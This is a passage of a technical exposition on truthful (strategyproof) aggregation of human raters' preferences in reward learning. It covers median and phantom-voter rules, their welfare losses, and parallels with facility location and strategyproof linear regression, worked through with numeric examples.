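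For the least favourable features, no truthful learner can do better than 1/d when there are at least d raters. If d of the answers each have their own feature and the raters form d types, this limit follows from the argument for types. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe language-model responses with 15 features in one experiment with 2,387 annotators. On a scale with no negative rewards, the worst-case loss factor there would be at most 15, the number of features.

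The same lottery works on the unit-range scale, where subtracting each rater's worst reward acts like one extra feature, so the loss factor is at most d + 1. The factor may be much smaller, because Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's bad case needs a separate feature for almost every answer, and linear preferences over a few features allow truthful rules that their limit doesn't cover. How fast the loss must grow with d on this scale remains open.

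## When does taking a median avoid the loss?

The limits in the previous sections rely on raters who can rank the answers in many different orders. If the answers lie along a line and every rater wants the chosen answer to be as close as possible to their favourite point on it, a learner can combine all the reports without a dictator or a lottery by taking the median of the raters' favourite points.

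### Answers along a line

Suppose a model can answer a medical question at any level of caution from 0 (full, specific advice) to 10 (a flat refusal). A rater has single-peaked preferences if they have one favourite level, their peak, and like answers less the further those answers are from it in either direction. Raters can rank answers on opposite sides of the peak in any order under this definition, so two raters with a peak at 4 may disagree about whether 2 is better than 7.

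This excludes most rankings. If three answers lie in the order a, b, c, nobody can rank b last, so only four of the six rankings can occur. With ten answers, only 512 of about 3.6 million rankings can occur.

The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem uses the missing rankings. One step, which rules out a menu of just a and b, requires a rater who ranks the answers a, c, b. No rater has that ranking if b lies between a and c. A learner can then add a fixed vote for b to the two raters' peaks and choose the median of the three. The raters get the answer they want if they agree, and b if one wants a and the other wants c.

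For any odd number of raters, the median peak works without a fixed vote. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits this finding to Duncan Black, who showed in 1948 that pairwise majority voting selects the median peak and that nobody gains by lying. Suppose five raters have peaks at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The median is 4 and the average is 5. The rater at 8 would like a more cautious model and considers four reports:

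| Report | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 |

Exaggerating raises the average but not the median. The rater at 8 can move the median only by reporting a level below 4, which moves it further from 8. The raters at 1 and 3 can move it only by reporting a level above 4, which moves it further from their favourites. The rater at 4 already has their favourite.

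Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a rule "uncompromising" if a rater whose peak lies on one side of the outcome can't change the outcome with any other report on that side. They prove that every truthful rule on a line has this property if it respects unanimous favourites. Part of the proof compares two possible raters who care only about distance. Suppose the outcome is 4 when a rater reports 8, and the rater reports 6 instead. The new outcome must lie between 4 and 8, or it would be farther from 6 than 4 is, and a rater with a peak at 6 would report 8. It must also be no closer to 8 than 4 is, or a rater with a peak at 8 would report 6. Only 4 meets both conditions.

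### Moulin's fixed votes

Like the median, choosing the lowest or second-lowest reported peak is a truthful rule on a line. Hervé Moulin found a single description of all these rules in 1980. The learner fixes some extra votes before any reports arrive, then takes the median of those votes and the raters' reported peaks. Economists call the fixed votes phantoms.

With five raters and four phantoms, the learner takes the median of nine numbers. If two phantoms are at 0 and two are at 10, they cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. If all four are at 0, the outcome is the lowest peak. If the phantoms are at 5, 6, 7 and 8, the outcome for the five peaks above is 6, which isn't any rater's favourite. The rater at 8 still can't raise the outcome by reporting 10.

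The number of phantoms depends on what a developer requires besides truthfulness. Weymark sets out Moulin's three results, which look like this for k raters:

| Further requirements | Form of the rule | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Only the peaks matter | Min–max rule | 2ᵏ |
| Only the peaks matter, and all raters count alike | Median of peaks and phantoms | k + 1 |
| Efficiency, and all raters count alike | Median of peaks and phantoms | k − 1 |

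A min–max rule assigns a fixed value to every group of raters, including the empty group. For each group, it takes the larger of the group's fixed value and the highest peak among its members. It then chooses the smallest of these results. Dictatorship by rater 1 is a min–max rule that assigns the lowest possible value to every group that includes rater 1 and the highest to every other group.

If all raters count alike, k + 1 phantoms are enough, but that many can override the raters' peaks. If the phantoms are all at 9 and every rater's peak is at 2, the median is 9. An efficient learner never chooses an answer when everyone prefers another. On a line, this means its choice must lie between the lowest and highest peaks, and k − 1 phantoms are too few to move the median outside that range.

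Moulin assumed that only the peaks matter. Weymark shows that this follows from truthfulness and efficiency, so the last row of the table doesn't need to assume it separately. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states the theorem in this form. More generally, a truthful rule depends only on peaks exactly when its possible answers include every answer between any two of them. A majority vote between levels 2 and 9 can't return the levels in between, and a rater with a peak at 5 might vote for either.

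These rules also withstand collusion. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), if no individual can manipulate a rule for single-peaked preferences, no group can either.

How much welfare a median loses depends on how raters' losses grow with distance from their peaks. The ordinary median is optimal if a rater's loss equals that distance, as in the standard facility location problem, but the average is optimal if the loss is the distance squared. In the example with five peaks, the mean squared distance is 9.2 at the average and 10.2 at the median. The difference is always the square of the gap between the average and the median, which here is 1.

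*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) finds that if loss is measured by squared distance and the developer expects peaks to be uniformly distributed, the best truthful rule spaces its phantoms evenly along the scale. If 70 of 100 raters have a peak at 0 and 30 have a peak at 10, this rule chooses 3, which is also the average, while the ordinary median chooses 0.

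Linear rewards can be single-peaked in this way. Suppose an answer at level x has the features x and x². A rater with the vector (2p, −1) values it at 2px − x², which is highest at x = p. But a rater with the vector (0, 1) most likes the level furthest from 0, and a rater with the vector (−10, 1) prefers both 0 and 10 to anything in between. To rely on Moulin's theorem, the developer must know that no rater has preferences like those of the last two.

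### Several features at once

Answers usually differ in more than one feature. A learner can take a separate median for each feature if raters' preferences are separable, meaning that a rater's preference about one feature doesn't depend on the level of any other. Border and Jordan prove that if raters have separable preferences with a single ideal point, every truthful rule that respects unanimity applies a truthful one-dimensional rule to the raters' ideal levels of each feature. These one-dimensional rules may differ, so a developer could use the ordinary median for length and the lowest ideal level for risk.

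Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, extend the idea of a single peak to several dimensions and similarly conclude that every truthful rule that can produce every alternative is a generalised median rule. These rules include dictatorships, but also many that share power among the raters.

If preferences aren't separable, coordinate-by-coordinate medians give raters a reason to lie. Suppose answers vary in length, x, and technical difficulty, y. A rater's ideal is a short and simple answer at (0, 0), but if the answer is going to be technical, they would rather have a longer one. Their loss is

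x² + y² − xy

The other two raters have ideals at (0, 1) and (1, 1). If everyone reports honestly, the medians give (0, 1), and the first rater's loss is 1. The other two already fix the difficulty at 1, so the first rater reports a length of 0.5 instead of 0. This changes the outcome to (0.5, 1) and reduces the first rater's loss to 0.75.

Border and Jordan show that if raters may have quadratic preferences with cross-terms like xy, even small ones, only dictatorships are truthful and unanimous. Zhou's *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (1991) proves more broadly that if raters may have any continuous and convex preferences, every truthful rule for a decision with more than one dimension is a dictatorship. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse option. Zhou's theorem requires this full range of preferences,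 and linear rewards are only a small part of it, so the theorem doesn't rule out truthful medians for raters who all have linear rewards.

### Settling each feature by its sign

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to reward learning by restricting the available policies. They assume that the average features a learner can achieve form a box, meaning that the learner can set each feature's average anywhere within its range, regardless of the others.

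Say that each feature's average can lie between −1 and 1, and write zⱼ for the average of feature j. A rater with the vector θ then has an expected reward of

θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_d z_d

This sum has no cross-terms, so the rater's preference about one feature doesn't depend on the values of the others. The rater wants zⱼ to be 1 if θⱼ is positive and −1 if θⱼ is negative. Their preferences on each feature are single-peaked, with the peak at one end of the range.

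When the learner sees every reported vector exactly, it takes the median of the reported values for each feature and chooses the best policy for this median vector. On a box, it sets zⱼ to 1 if the median for feature j is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature.

Suppose a rater has a positive value for some feature. If the median is also positive, the rater already has what they want. If it is negative, more than half of the reports are negative, and all of those come from other raters. Raising their own report from 0.1 to 100 leaves that majority in place, and reporting a negative number only adds to it. The rater can't gain by misreporting any feature, and the total is a sum over features, so honesty is a best choice overall.

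With an even number of raters, the rule must choose one of the reported values as the median. Many programs instead average the two middle values, which would let raters gain by exaggerating. If two raters report −0.1 and 1, the averaged median is 0.45 and the feature goes up. If the first rater reports −2 instead, the averaged median is −0.5 and the feature goes down.

The box allows this learner to avoid dictatorship, but the examples behind the factor k don't have one. In those examples, each answer has its own feature, so the average of a feature is the probability of choosing that answer. A policy can choose a1 with probability 1, or a2 with probability 1. A box containing both policies would also have to contain one that chooses both answers with probability 1, which is impossible because probabilities add up to 1. Raising one answer's probability lowers another's, so a learner can't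 set each probability separately.

If a developer uses the median learner in such a case anyway, raters can manipulate it. Suppose three raters have these unit-range rewards:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The learner picks b. If rater 1 reports that b is worth only 0.1, the median for b falls to 0.1 and the learner picks a, rater 1's favourite.

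Economists have studied the same difficulty for raters with ideal points. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, give an example with two coordinates that can't add up to more than 1. Three raters have ideals at (5/8, 2/8), (4/8, 2/8) and (2/8, 5/8). Under the rule, raising the first coordinate takes two votes, but raising the second takes only one. The result is (4/8, 5/8), which is unavailable because its coordinates add up to 9/8.

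They prove that truthful rules for such sets are still generalised medians, but the rules for different coordinates have to fit together. If every coordinate needs the same number of votes Q to rise, then with d coordinates and k raters, the learner stays within the set only if

dQ > (d − 1)k

With two coordinates and three raters, Q = 2 is enough, so ordinary majorities work. With ten coordinates and ten raters, Q must be 10, which gives every rater a veto over every increase. The theorem's assumptions about preferences exclude linear rewards over answer probabilities, but its condition shows how quickly the freedom to vote on each coordinate disappears when the coordinates must add up to a fixed total.

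A single prompt rarely produces a box. Each corner of a box must be the feature vector of some answer, because no mixture of other points in the box equals it. A box with d features therefore needs at least 2ᵈ answers, or 32,768 for 15 features. A box is easier to obtain if a model handles many prompts and each feature varies on its own set of prompts.

### Voting query by query

A learner that handles many prompts can also hold a vote on each prompt instead of each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues study models that answer a stream of queries, each with two possible answers. A rater's reported vector determines which answer they prefer on each query. For every query, the developer chooses a function f that turns the raters' votes into a number between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the model always gives the first answer, −1 means it always gives the second, and 0 means it gives each with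 equal probability.

The function must never make an answer less likely when that answer gains a vote, and it must follow a unanimous vote. Each query can have its own function, so a developer could require a two-thirds majority on some queries and give certain raters more weight on others.

All such rules are truthful. Write vᵢ for how much more rater i values the first answer to a query than the second. Compared with a coin flip, the rater then gains

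½ × f(votes) × vᵢ

from that query, and their welfare is the average of these gains over all queries. The rater controls only their own vote. If vᵢ is positive, the gain rises with f, so voting for the first answer is best. If it is negative, voting for the second is best. An honest vector produces the right vote on every query at once, so no other vector can do better.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these rules as the counterpart of generalised median rules, and when all raters count alike, phantoms make the connection exact. The function f then depends only on how many of the k raters vote for the first answer, so it is a rising list of k + 1 values, one for each count from 0 to k. These values are Moulin's k + 1 phantoms for raters whose peaks all lie at −1 or 1. Unanimity fixes the lowest value at −1 and the highest at 1, leaving k − 1 to choose. The rule is a majority vote if half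 of the phantoms are at each end, and a random dictatorship if they are evenly spaced.

Voting on queries doesn't require a box. Suppose the only query compares two answers, and the first has one more unit of each of two features. Three raters have the vectors (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the first answer is worth 1, 1 and −1 more to them than the second. A majority vote picks the first answer, which also has the higher average reward. But the median vector is (−0.5, −0.5), so the median learner picks the second answer. It chooses as if it could lower each feature separately, but this query only lets it raise or lower both together.

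A model with few features may not be able to answer every query exactly as the votes require. But a single fixed model can still come as close as the developer likes to the welfare that the votes would produce, as it can with random dictatorship.

### What the median still costs

A median protects the learner from exaggeration by ignoring how strongly raters feel, and this can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose 100 raters care about one feature, whose average can lie between −1 and 1. Seventy of them have a value of −0.1 and thirty have a value of 1. The average value is

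(70 × (−0.1) + 30 × 1) / 100 = 0.23

The best policy therefore sets the feature to 1, for an average reward of 0.23. The median is −0.1, so the learner sets the feature to −1, and the average reward is −0.23. If we shift each rater's rewards so that their worst outcome has reward 0, the average reward is 0.6 for the best policy and 0.14 for the learner's policy, a loss factor of about 4.3.

Adding raters in the same proportions doesn't help. With 7,000 raters at −0.1 and 3,000 at 1, the median is still −0.1 and the average is still 0.23.

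By the scale argument, no other truthful learner can reliably avoid this mistake. Any such learner would have to set the feature to the same level whether the seventy raters had a value of −0.1 or −1, and if their value were −1, the right level would be −1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless claim that their median learner converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of raters and labels grow. They rely on a lemma that, when raters are drawn at random from a population where extreme values are rare enough, the gap between the median and the average of their vectors shrinks in proportion to √(d/k). A population with 70 per cent of raters at −0.1 and 30 per cent at 1 has no extreme values, so it meets the lemma's condition. But the gap between its median and average approaches 0.33 as the number of raters grows.

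The proof goes wrong when it bounds the chance that at least half of the sampled raters lie some distance t to one side of the population's average. This chance shrinks as the sample grows only if less than half of the population lies that far to that side. In the example, 70 per cent of the population lies 0.33 below the average, so a larger sample makes it more likely that at least half of the sampled raters lie there too.

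The lemma applies to populations whose median and average coincide on every feature and that have enough raters near the middle, such as populations that follow a bell curve. Symmetry alone isn't enough, because if half of the population is at −1 and half is at 1, the average of a large sample is close to 0 but its median is −1 or 1.

The learner needs less than the lemma guarantees to choose the right policy on a box, because it uses only the sign of each median. It makes no mistake if each median has the same sign as the corresponding average. A population with 70 per cent at 0.1 and 30 per cent at 1 is just as skewed as the first one, but both its median and its average are positive. The learner fails when a majority with weak preferences opposes a minority with much stronger ones.

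The welfare guarantee for the approximately truthful version, which estimates the vectors from labels, also fails for skewed populations. It relies on the same gap between median and average shrinking, and adds an estimation error proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of labels per rater.

With a single feature, the unit-range scale removes the median's loss, because seventy raters then count for more than thirty. With several features, it doesn't. Suppose three features can each lie between 0 and 1, and three raters have these vectors:

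- rater 1: (1, −0.01, −0.01)
- rater 2: (−0.01, 1, −0.01)
- rater 3: (−0.01, −0.01, 1)

Each of the three raters cares a great deal about a different feature and very slightly dislikes the other two. Each feature has two raters who oppose it, so the median learner sets all three features to 0 and each rater gets a reward of 0. All three raters would prefer setting every feature to 1, which would give each of them 0.98. Taking the median separately for each feature can therefore be inefficient, even though each median is efficient on its own feature.

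On the unit-range scale, the learner's policy is worth about 0.02 to each rater and the best policy about 0.98, so the loss factor is about 50 with only three raters. The factor grows without limit as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero. A random dictatorship would set one feature to 1 and the others to 0, which is worth about 0.34 on average.

No single rater can gain by lying to the median learner, but two raters can gain by lying together. If raters 1 and 2 both report that they want the first two features, each gets 0.99 instead of 0. Medians therefore protect against collusion on a line, but not when there are several features.

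## What do facility location and regression show about losses that grow with the number of people?

A dictatorship's guarantee gets worse with every extra rater, while a median's loss depends on how strongly people feel and doesn't grow with their number. Researchers have studied this contrast most closely in a simpler problem called facility location. Suppose k people live along a street, and each reports an address to a planner who will build a library. Everyone wants the library as near as possible, and some may lie about where they live.

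Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, made this problem the standard test of truthful rules that use no payments. Computer scientists usually accept approximate solutions when the best one takes too long to compute. Here the best location is easy to compute, but choosing it can give people a reason to lie. Procaccia and Tennenholtz therefore measure how much quality they must give up to get honest reports. They chose a problem with enough structure that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. The street can also represent a scale of opinion, such as each person's preferred income tax rate.

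A person's cost is their distance from the facility. The loss factor is now the worst-case ratio of the cost a rule produces to the lowest possible cost.

### One facility on a line

Placing the facility at the median address is truthful and also minimises total distance. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009) give a one-line proof of the second point in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*. Moving the facility away from the median lengthens the journeys of at least half the people by the distance moved, and shortens each other person's journey by at most that distance.

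A planner placing a fire station may care most about whoever lives furthest from it. The best location is then the midpoint between the two outermost people, and either of them can pull it closer by misreporting where they live. With people at 0 and 1, the midpoint is 1/2, but if the person at 1 reports 2, it moves to 1.

Building at the leftmost address is truthful, but the largest distance is then the full width of the group, twice what it would be at the midpoint, so the loss factor is 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic truthful rule does better. Suppose one did. With people at 0 and 1, it must build at some point y strictly between them. Now suppose the second person really lives at y. To keep its factor below 2, the rule must build strictly between 0 and y. But this person can report 1 instead, and the rule then builds at y, where they live, so the rule is not truthful.

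A lottery lowers the factor to 3/2. The facility goes at the leftmost address with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the rightmost person reports an address a small distance δ to the right of their home, the midpoint moves δ/2 closer to them, which reduces their expected distance from the facility by δ/4. But the rightmost location moves δ past their home, which increases their expected distance by δ/4, so they gain nothing.

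No truthful lottery can guarantee an expected largest distance below 3/2 times the smallest possible. With people at 0 and 1, their expected distances from the facility add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the person at 1, expects a distance of at least 1/2. If that person lived at 2 instead, the facility's expected distance from the point 1 would still have to be at least 1/2, because otherwise someone living at 1 would gain by reporting 2. The best location is now 1, where the largest distance is 1, and placing the facility a distance d away from it raises the largest distance to 1 + d. The expected largest distance is therefore at least 3/2.

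Neither factor depends on k, because we can put any number of extra people in the middle without changing the proofs. The factor is also independent of k for measures between total and largest distance. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) studies measures that raise each distance to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. A higher p gives more weight to people who live far away. The median's loss factor is 2^(1 − 1/p), which rises from 1 towards 2 as p grows, and no deterministic truthful rule has a smaller one.

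### Two facilities

The number of people starts to matter when the planner builds two libraries and each person uses the nearer one. A developer who decided to release two models and let each person use the one they prefer would face a similar problem.

To minimise total distance, the planner splits the people into a left and a right group and builds one facility at the median of each. This gives people a reason to lie about their addresses, because a false address can change which split is best. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton, 2025) gives an example with four people at −10, 0, 0 and 11. The best plan builds at 0 and 11, so the person at −10 travels 10. If that person reports −12, the best plan for the reported addresses builds at −12 and 0, and they travel only 2.

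Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that with many people, any deterministic truthful rule for placing two facilities has a loss factor of at least about 3/2. In their example, one person lives at −1, one at 1 and everyone else at 0. A good rule must build close to 0, so one of the outer two, say the person at 1, travels a distance of about 1. If that person lived at 3/2 instead, building at 0 and 3/2 would give a total distance of only 1. But a truthful rule can't build within about 1 of the point 1 in this second case, because someone living at 1 would then report 3/2 to shorten their journey. The total distance is therefore at least about 3/2.

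A later paper raised the bound to 2. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games*, then proved a bound of (k − 1)/2, the first that grows with the number of people. They first show that under a truthful rule, people who share an address can't gain by lying together, because we can change their reports one at a time. Such a group therefore has a menu of places where it can get a facility, just as one person does.

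Suppose half of a crowd lives at a, the other half at b, and one more person lives further to the right. Suppose also that the menu of the crowd at a has a gap somewhere to the left of b:

1. Move this crowd into the gap, a small distance ε from its left edge. The edge is now the nearest place on the crowd's menu, so the rule builds there.
2. Move the lone person to the edge as well. The facility stays, because that location was already on the lone person's menu and is now their favourite.
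3. The rule has one facility left for two crowds of (k − 1)/2 people. Wherever it builds, at least one crowd has to travel ε or more.
4. Building one facility at each crowd would cost only ε, the lone person's journey. The loss factor is therefore at least (k − 1)/2.

A rule with a smaller factor can't have such gaps, so it must build at a whenever a crowd lives there. By a similar argument, it must also build at b. But if a and b are almost the same place and the lone person lives far away, the rule wastes a facility and its factor is even larger.

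Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, characterized the deterministic truthful rules whose loss factor is bounded for each number of people k. With five or more people, any such rule either always builds at the leftmost and rightmost addresses or always gives one fixed person, the dictator, a facility at their own address. The best factor among these rules is exactly k − 2.

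The two-extremes rule achieves it. In the best plan, the people in each group travel a combined distance of at least the group's width, because the two at its ends must together travel that far. Under the two-extremes rule, nobody travels further than the width of their own group, so nobody travels further than the optimal total. The two people at the extremes don't travel at all, so the total for everyone is at most k − 2 times the optimal total.

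Suppose that of 12 people, one lives at 0, ten live at 1 and one lives at 2. The two-extremes rule builds at 0 and 2, so the ten people in the middle travel a total distance of 10. Building at 0 and 1 would reduce the total distance to 1, so the loss factor is 10, which is k − 2 with k = 12. If someone at 1 reported an address outside the range from 0 to 2, they would only move a facility further away, and any other report would change nothing.

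Choosing a dictator helps only if the planner happens to pick the right person. The known rule of this kind builds one facility where the dictator lives, then measures the distance from there to the furthest person on each side. It builds the second facility on the side with the longer distance, either at that distance from the dictator or at twice the shorter one, whichever is greater. If one of the ten people at 1 is the dictator, the facilities go at 1 and 3 and the total is 2. If the dictator lives at 0, they go at 0 and 2 and the total is 10 again. In the worst case, this rule's total is k − 1 times the lowest possible total. For example, if the dictator lives at 1, one person at 0 and the other ten at 2, the rule again builds at 1 and 3, and the total is 11 when it could have been 1.

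A planner could also build both facilities at the median. This rule gives no one a reason to lie, and in the original example people travel a total distance of only 2, a fifth of the total under the two-extremes rule. But if six people live at 0 and six at 100, a facility at each address would leave no one needing to travel, while the median rule makes six people travel 100 each, so its loss factor is infinite. Any rule with a finite factor must build at both addresses whenever people live at only two, and this requirement rules out most of the alternatives.

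Fotakis and Tzamos prove that with three or more facilities on a line, no deterministic truthful rule that treats everyone alike has a bounded factor, even if there is only one more person than there are facilities. If the streets form a star, no deterministic truthful rule has a bounded factor even for two facilities and three people, with or without a dictator.

### Lotteries and weaker forms of truthfulness

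Lu and colleagues use a lottery to reduce the factor to at most 4, however many people there are. The lottery picks a person at random and places the first facility at their address. It then picks a second person, with probability proportional to their distance from the first facility, and places the other facility at that person's address.

A person who pretends to live further from the first facility is more likely to get the second one, but in the wrong place, while pretending to live closer makes getting it less likely. Lu and colleagues prove that neither lie ever helps the person who tells it. Their proof uses only the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so the rule is strategyproof in any metric space.

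The table compares the rules for one person at 0, ten at 1 and one at 2.

| Rule | Total distance in the example | Worst-case loss factor |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, not truthful | 1 | 1 |
| Two extremes | 10 | k − 2 |
| Dictator who lives at 1 | 2 | k − 1 |
| Both facilities at the median | 2 | infinite |
| Lottery of Lu and colleagues | 1.25 on average | 4 |

The lottery does well here because the first person drawn usually lives at 1. Even if it draws the person at 0 first, the ten people in the middle account for ten of the twelve units of total distance from 0, so the second facility probably goes to one of them. A deterministic truthful rule can't use the size of the group in this way.

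With three facilities, the same lottery is no longer truthful, because a person can lie to influence the second draw and benefit from the third. *In Defense of Bureaucracy in the Metric Facility Location Problem* (Gravin and Scheder, 2012) restores truthfulness by requiring anyone whose reported address is chosen for a facility to use that facility, even if another is closer to their real home. The loss factor is then at most four times the number of facilities.

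Fullerton and colleagues point out that a deterministic rule's factor still grows in proportion to k even if the rule tolerates lies that shorten a person's journey by up to some constant factor. They avoid this growth by tolerating such lies and also letting the facilities leave the line. Their rule finds the best plan for the reported addresses, then moves each facility sideways by the plan's total distance divided by the number of people the facility serves. The detours to each facility add up to the plan's original total distance, so with two facilities the total at most triples. In the example with 12 people, the total is 3 instead of 10.

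### How far the comparison with reward learning goes

Deterministic truthful rules in both problems lose so much because they can't respond to where most people are. The reward learner follows one rater even if all the others agree on something else. The two-extremes rule builds at the same two places whether ten people live between them or ten thousand. The factor grows because each rule ignores more people who want the same thing.

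The causes differ, though. In facility location, everyone's loss grows at the same rate with distance, so nobody can hide how strongly they feel. The argument that limits every truthful reward learner, including those that use lotteries, to 1/k of the optimum works by changing one rater's strength of preference, so it has no counterpart in facility location.

The factor k − 2 also depends on measuring cost instead of welfare. Suppose the street has length 1 and each person's reward is 1 minus their distance from the nearer facility. Under the two-extremes rule, everyone lives between the two facilities, so nobody is more than 1/2 from the nearer one and every reward is at least 1/2. No reward can exceed 1, so the loss factor is at most 2, however many people there are. In the example with 12 people, the street has length 2. If rewards are 2 minus the distance, the two-extremes rule gets a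 total reward of 14 and the best plan gets 23. The loss factor falls from 10 to about 1.6, although the facilities are in the same places.

Choosing one person at random also has very different effects in the two problems. In reward learning it can lose a factor of k. With a single facility, Alon and colleagues show that it loses at most a factor of 2 − 2/k on any network. Write o for the best location. The distance between persons i and j is at most i's distance to o plus j's distance to o. Adding this up over all pairs of different people counts each person's distance to o exactly 2(k − 1) times, and dividing by k for the random draw gives

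expected total distance ≤ (2 − 2/k) × optimal total distance

If most people live near o, the person drawn probably does too, and everyone else is then not much further from that person than from o. Rewards don't always have this property, as the earlier example of 1,000 people with a shared second choice shows.

Truthful deterministic rules for a single facility can also lose a factor that grows with k if the network isn't a line or a tree. Alon and colleagues report that every such rule is nearly a dictatorship on a circle, such as the possible hours for a group's daily meeting. A rule that ignores everyone's reports limits the loss to a factor of m in reward learning, but its factor is infinite in facility location because everybody might live at the same address.

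### More dimensions

Two papers from September 2026 study how the loss changes as the number of dimensions grows. Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, return to one facility and the largest distance, but let people live anywhere in d-dimensional space. They find that with only two people, a second dimension lowers the best factor from 3/2 on a line to √2 (about 1.41) in a plane. Their proof that no lottery does better assumes that moving, turning or enlarging the whole map changes the facility's location in the same way.

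The rule draws a square with the two reported addresses at opposite corners, then builds at one of the other two corners, chosen by a coin flip. If people live at (0, 0) and (1, 0), both possible locations are about 0.71 from each of them, while the midpoint would be 0.5 away. If the second person reports (2, 0) instead, the possible locations move to (1, 1) and (1, −1), directly above and below that person's home at a distance of 1. Exaggerating brings the facility closer along the line between the homes but moves it further away perpendicular to that line. Leaving the line helps Fullerton and colleagues for the same reason.

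With many people and many dimensions, lotteries offer almost no improvement over a dictatorship on this measure. Nguyễn and colleagues prove that in a plane, the factor of any truthful lottery is at least about 1.605 when there are many people, and that this lower bound approaches 2 as the number of dimensions also grows. A dictatorship, which builds at one person's address, keeps the factor at or below 2 however many people there are, so the loss stays bounded.

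### Regression: counting coefficients instead of people

In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the loss grows with the number of dimensions, d, instead of the number of people. Each person i has d public features xᵢ, such as the size and age of a house, and a private label yᵢ, such as the house's value. The rule chooses d coefficients β and predicts xᵢ · β for person i, who wants this prediction to be close to their true label. The planner wants to minimize the total squared error.

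Ordinary least squares achieves this if everyone is honest, but people can pull their own predictions towards their labels by exaggerating. With a single coefficient and the same feature for everyone, the rule predicts one number for all. The problem is then facility location with squared distances, where least squares gives the average and the best deterministic truthful rule is a median. If 51 people have the label 0 and 49 have the label 1, the median's squared error is 49 and the average's is 24.99, so the loss factor is 1.96. This factor is at most 2 for any number of people.

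For general features, the best known guarantee for a deterministic truthful rule was a factor of k, and the best lower bound was 2. Huang and colleagues prove that the smallest factor such a rule can guarantee in the worst case is exactly d + 1.

Minimising the sum of absolute errors was already known to be truthful. Like a median, the fit doesn't change if someone whose label is above their prediction raises the label further. But it can fit badly if some people's features are much larger than others'. Suppose we fit a single coefficient to 101 people, where 100 have the feature 1 and the label 0, and one has the feature 99 and the label 99. The total absolute error is 99 with a coefficient of 0 and 100 with a coefficient of 1, so the fitted coefficient is 0. Its squared error is 99², or 9,801, which is about 99 times the least-squares minimum of about 99.

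Huang and colleagues fix this by giving people different weights. A person's leverage, τᵢ, is how far their own least-squares prediction moves when their label rises by 1. The rule chooses the coefficients that minimise

√τ₁ × |y₁ − x₁ · β| + … + √τₖ × |yₖ − xₖ · β|

It breaks ties by a fixed rule. Leverage depends only on public features, so nobody can change their weight by lying. In the example, the person whose feature is 99 has a leverage of about 0.99, and each of the others has about 0.0001. The rule now sets the coefficient to 1, which gives a squared error of 100 and a loss factor of about 1.01.

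The leverages of all k people add up to d, which is how the number of coefficients enters the proof:

1. Treat the k errors as a vector and split it into two perpendicular parts, one that no choice of coefficients can change and one that the coefficients control. The squared length of the fixed part is the optimal squared error, OPT.
2. An error of 1 for person i alone adds a vector of length √τᵢ to the part that the coefficients control. The length of this part is therefore at most the weighted sum that the rule minimises.
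3. Since the rule minimises this sum, it is no larger than the same sum for the least-squares fit.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum for the least-squares fit is at most √(τ₁ + … + τₖ) × √OPT, which is √(d × OPT).

The part of the squared error that the coefficients control is therefore at most d × OPT, so the total is at most (d + 1) × OPT. Huang and colleagues proposed the weights and report that ChatGPT derived this guarantee.

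The lower-bound example has exactly d + 1 people, so the old and new guarantees are the same there. They differ when there are more people. With 15 coefficients and 10,000 people, the old guarantee is a factor of 10,000 and the new one is a factor of 16.

The regression result doesn't carry over directly to reward learning, even though both models are linear, because the planner in regression knows each person's features and each person cares about only one number, their own prediction. In reward learning, the features describe the answers, and every rater cares about the whole policy. The closest parallel is the lottery over d answers, whose loss factor is at most d when rewards are non-negative.

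### Why a lottery helps with absolute loss but not squared loss

A deterministic rule that is truthful when people care about their absolute error is also truthful when they care about their squared error, and vice versa, because both errors rank single predictions by how close they are. With a lottery, people compare expected losses, so the form of the loss matters. The planner measures squared error in both cases.

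If people care about absolute error, a lottery brings the planner's loss factor down to

2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1)

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. With 15 coefficients the factor is about 1.89 instead of 16, and no truthful lottery can guarantee a lower one. The rule draws about d/2 people at random, favouring groups whose features differ. It fits their labels exactly, then uses the remaining freedom to minimise the squared error over everyone. With one coefficient and the same feature for everyone, it predicts the average half the time and a randomly drawn person's label otherwise, which gives a factor of 3/2.

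Suppose a person with leverage τ overstates their label by δ. When d is even, the rule draws them with probability τ/2 and fits the false label exactly, which raises their expected loss by τδ/2. If the rule doesn't draw them, the lie may move their prediction closer to the true label, but this lowers their expected loss by at most τδ/2, so they can't gain by lying.

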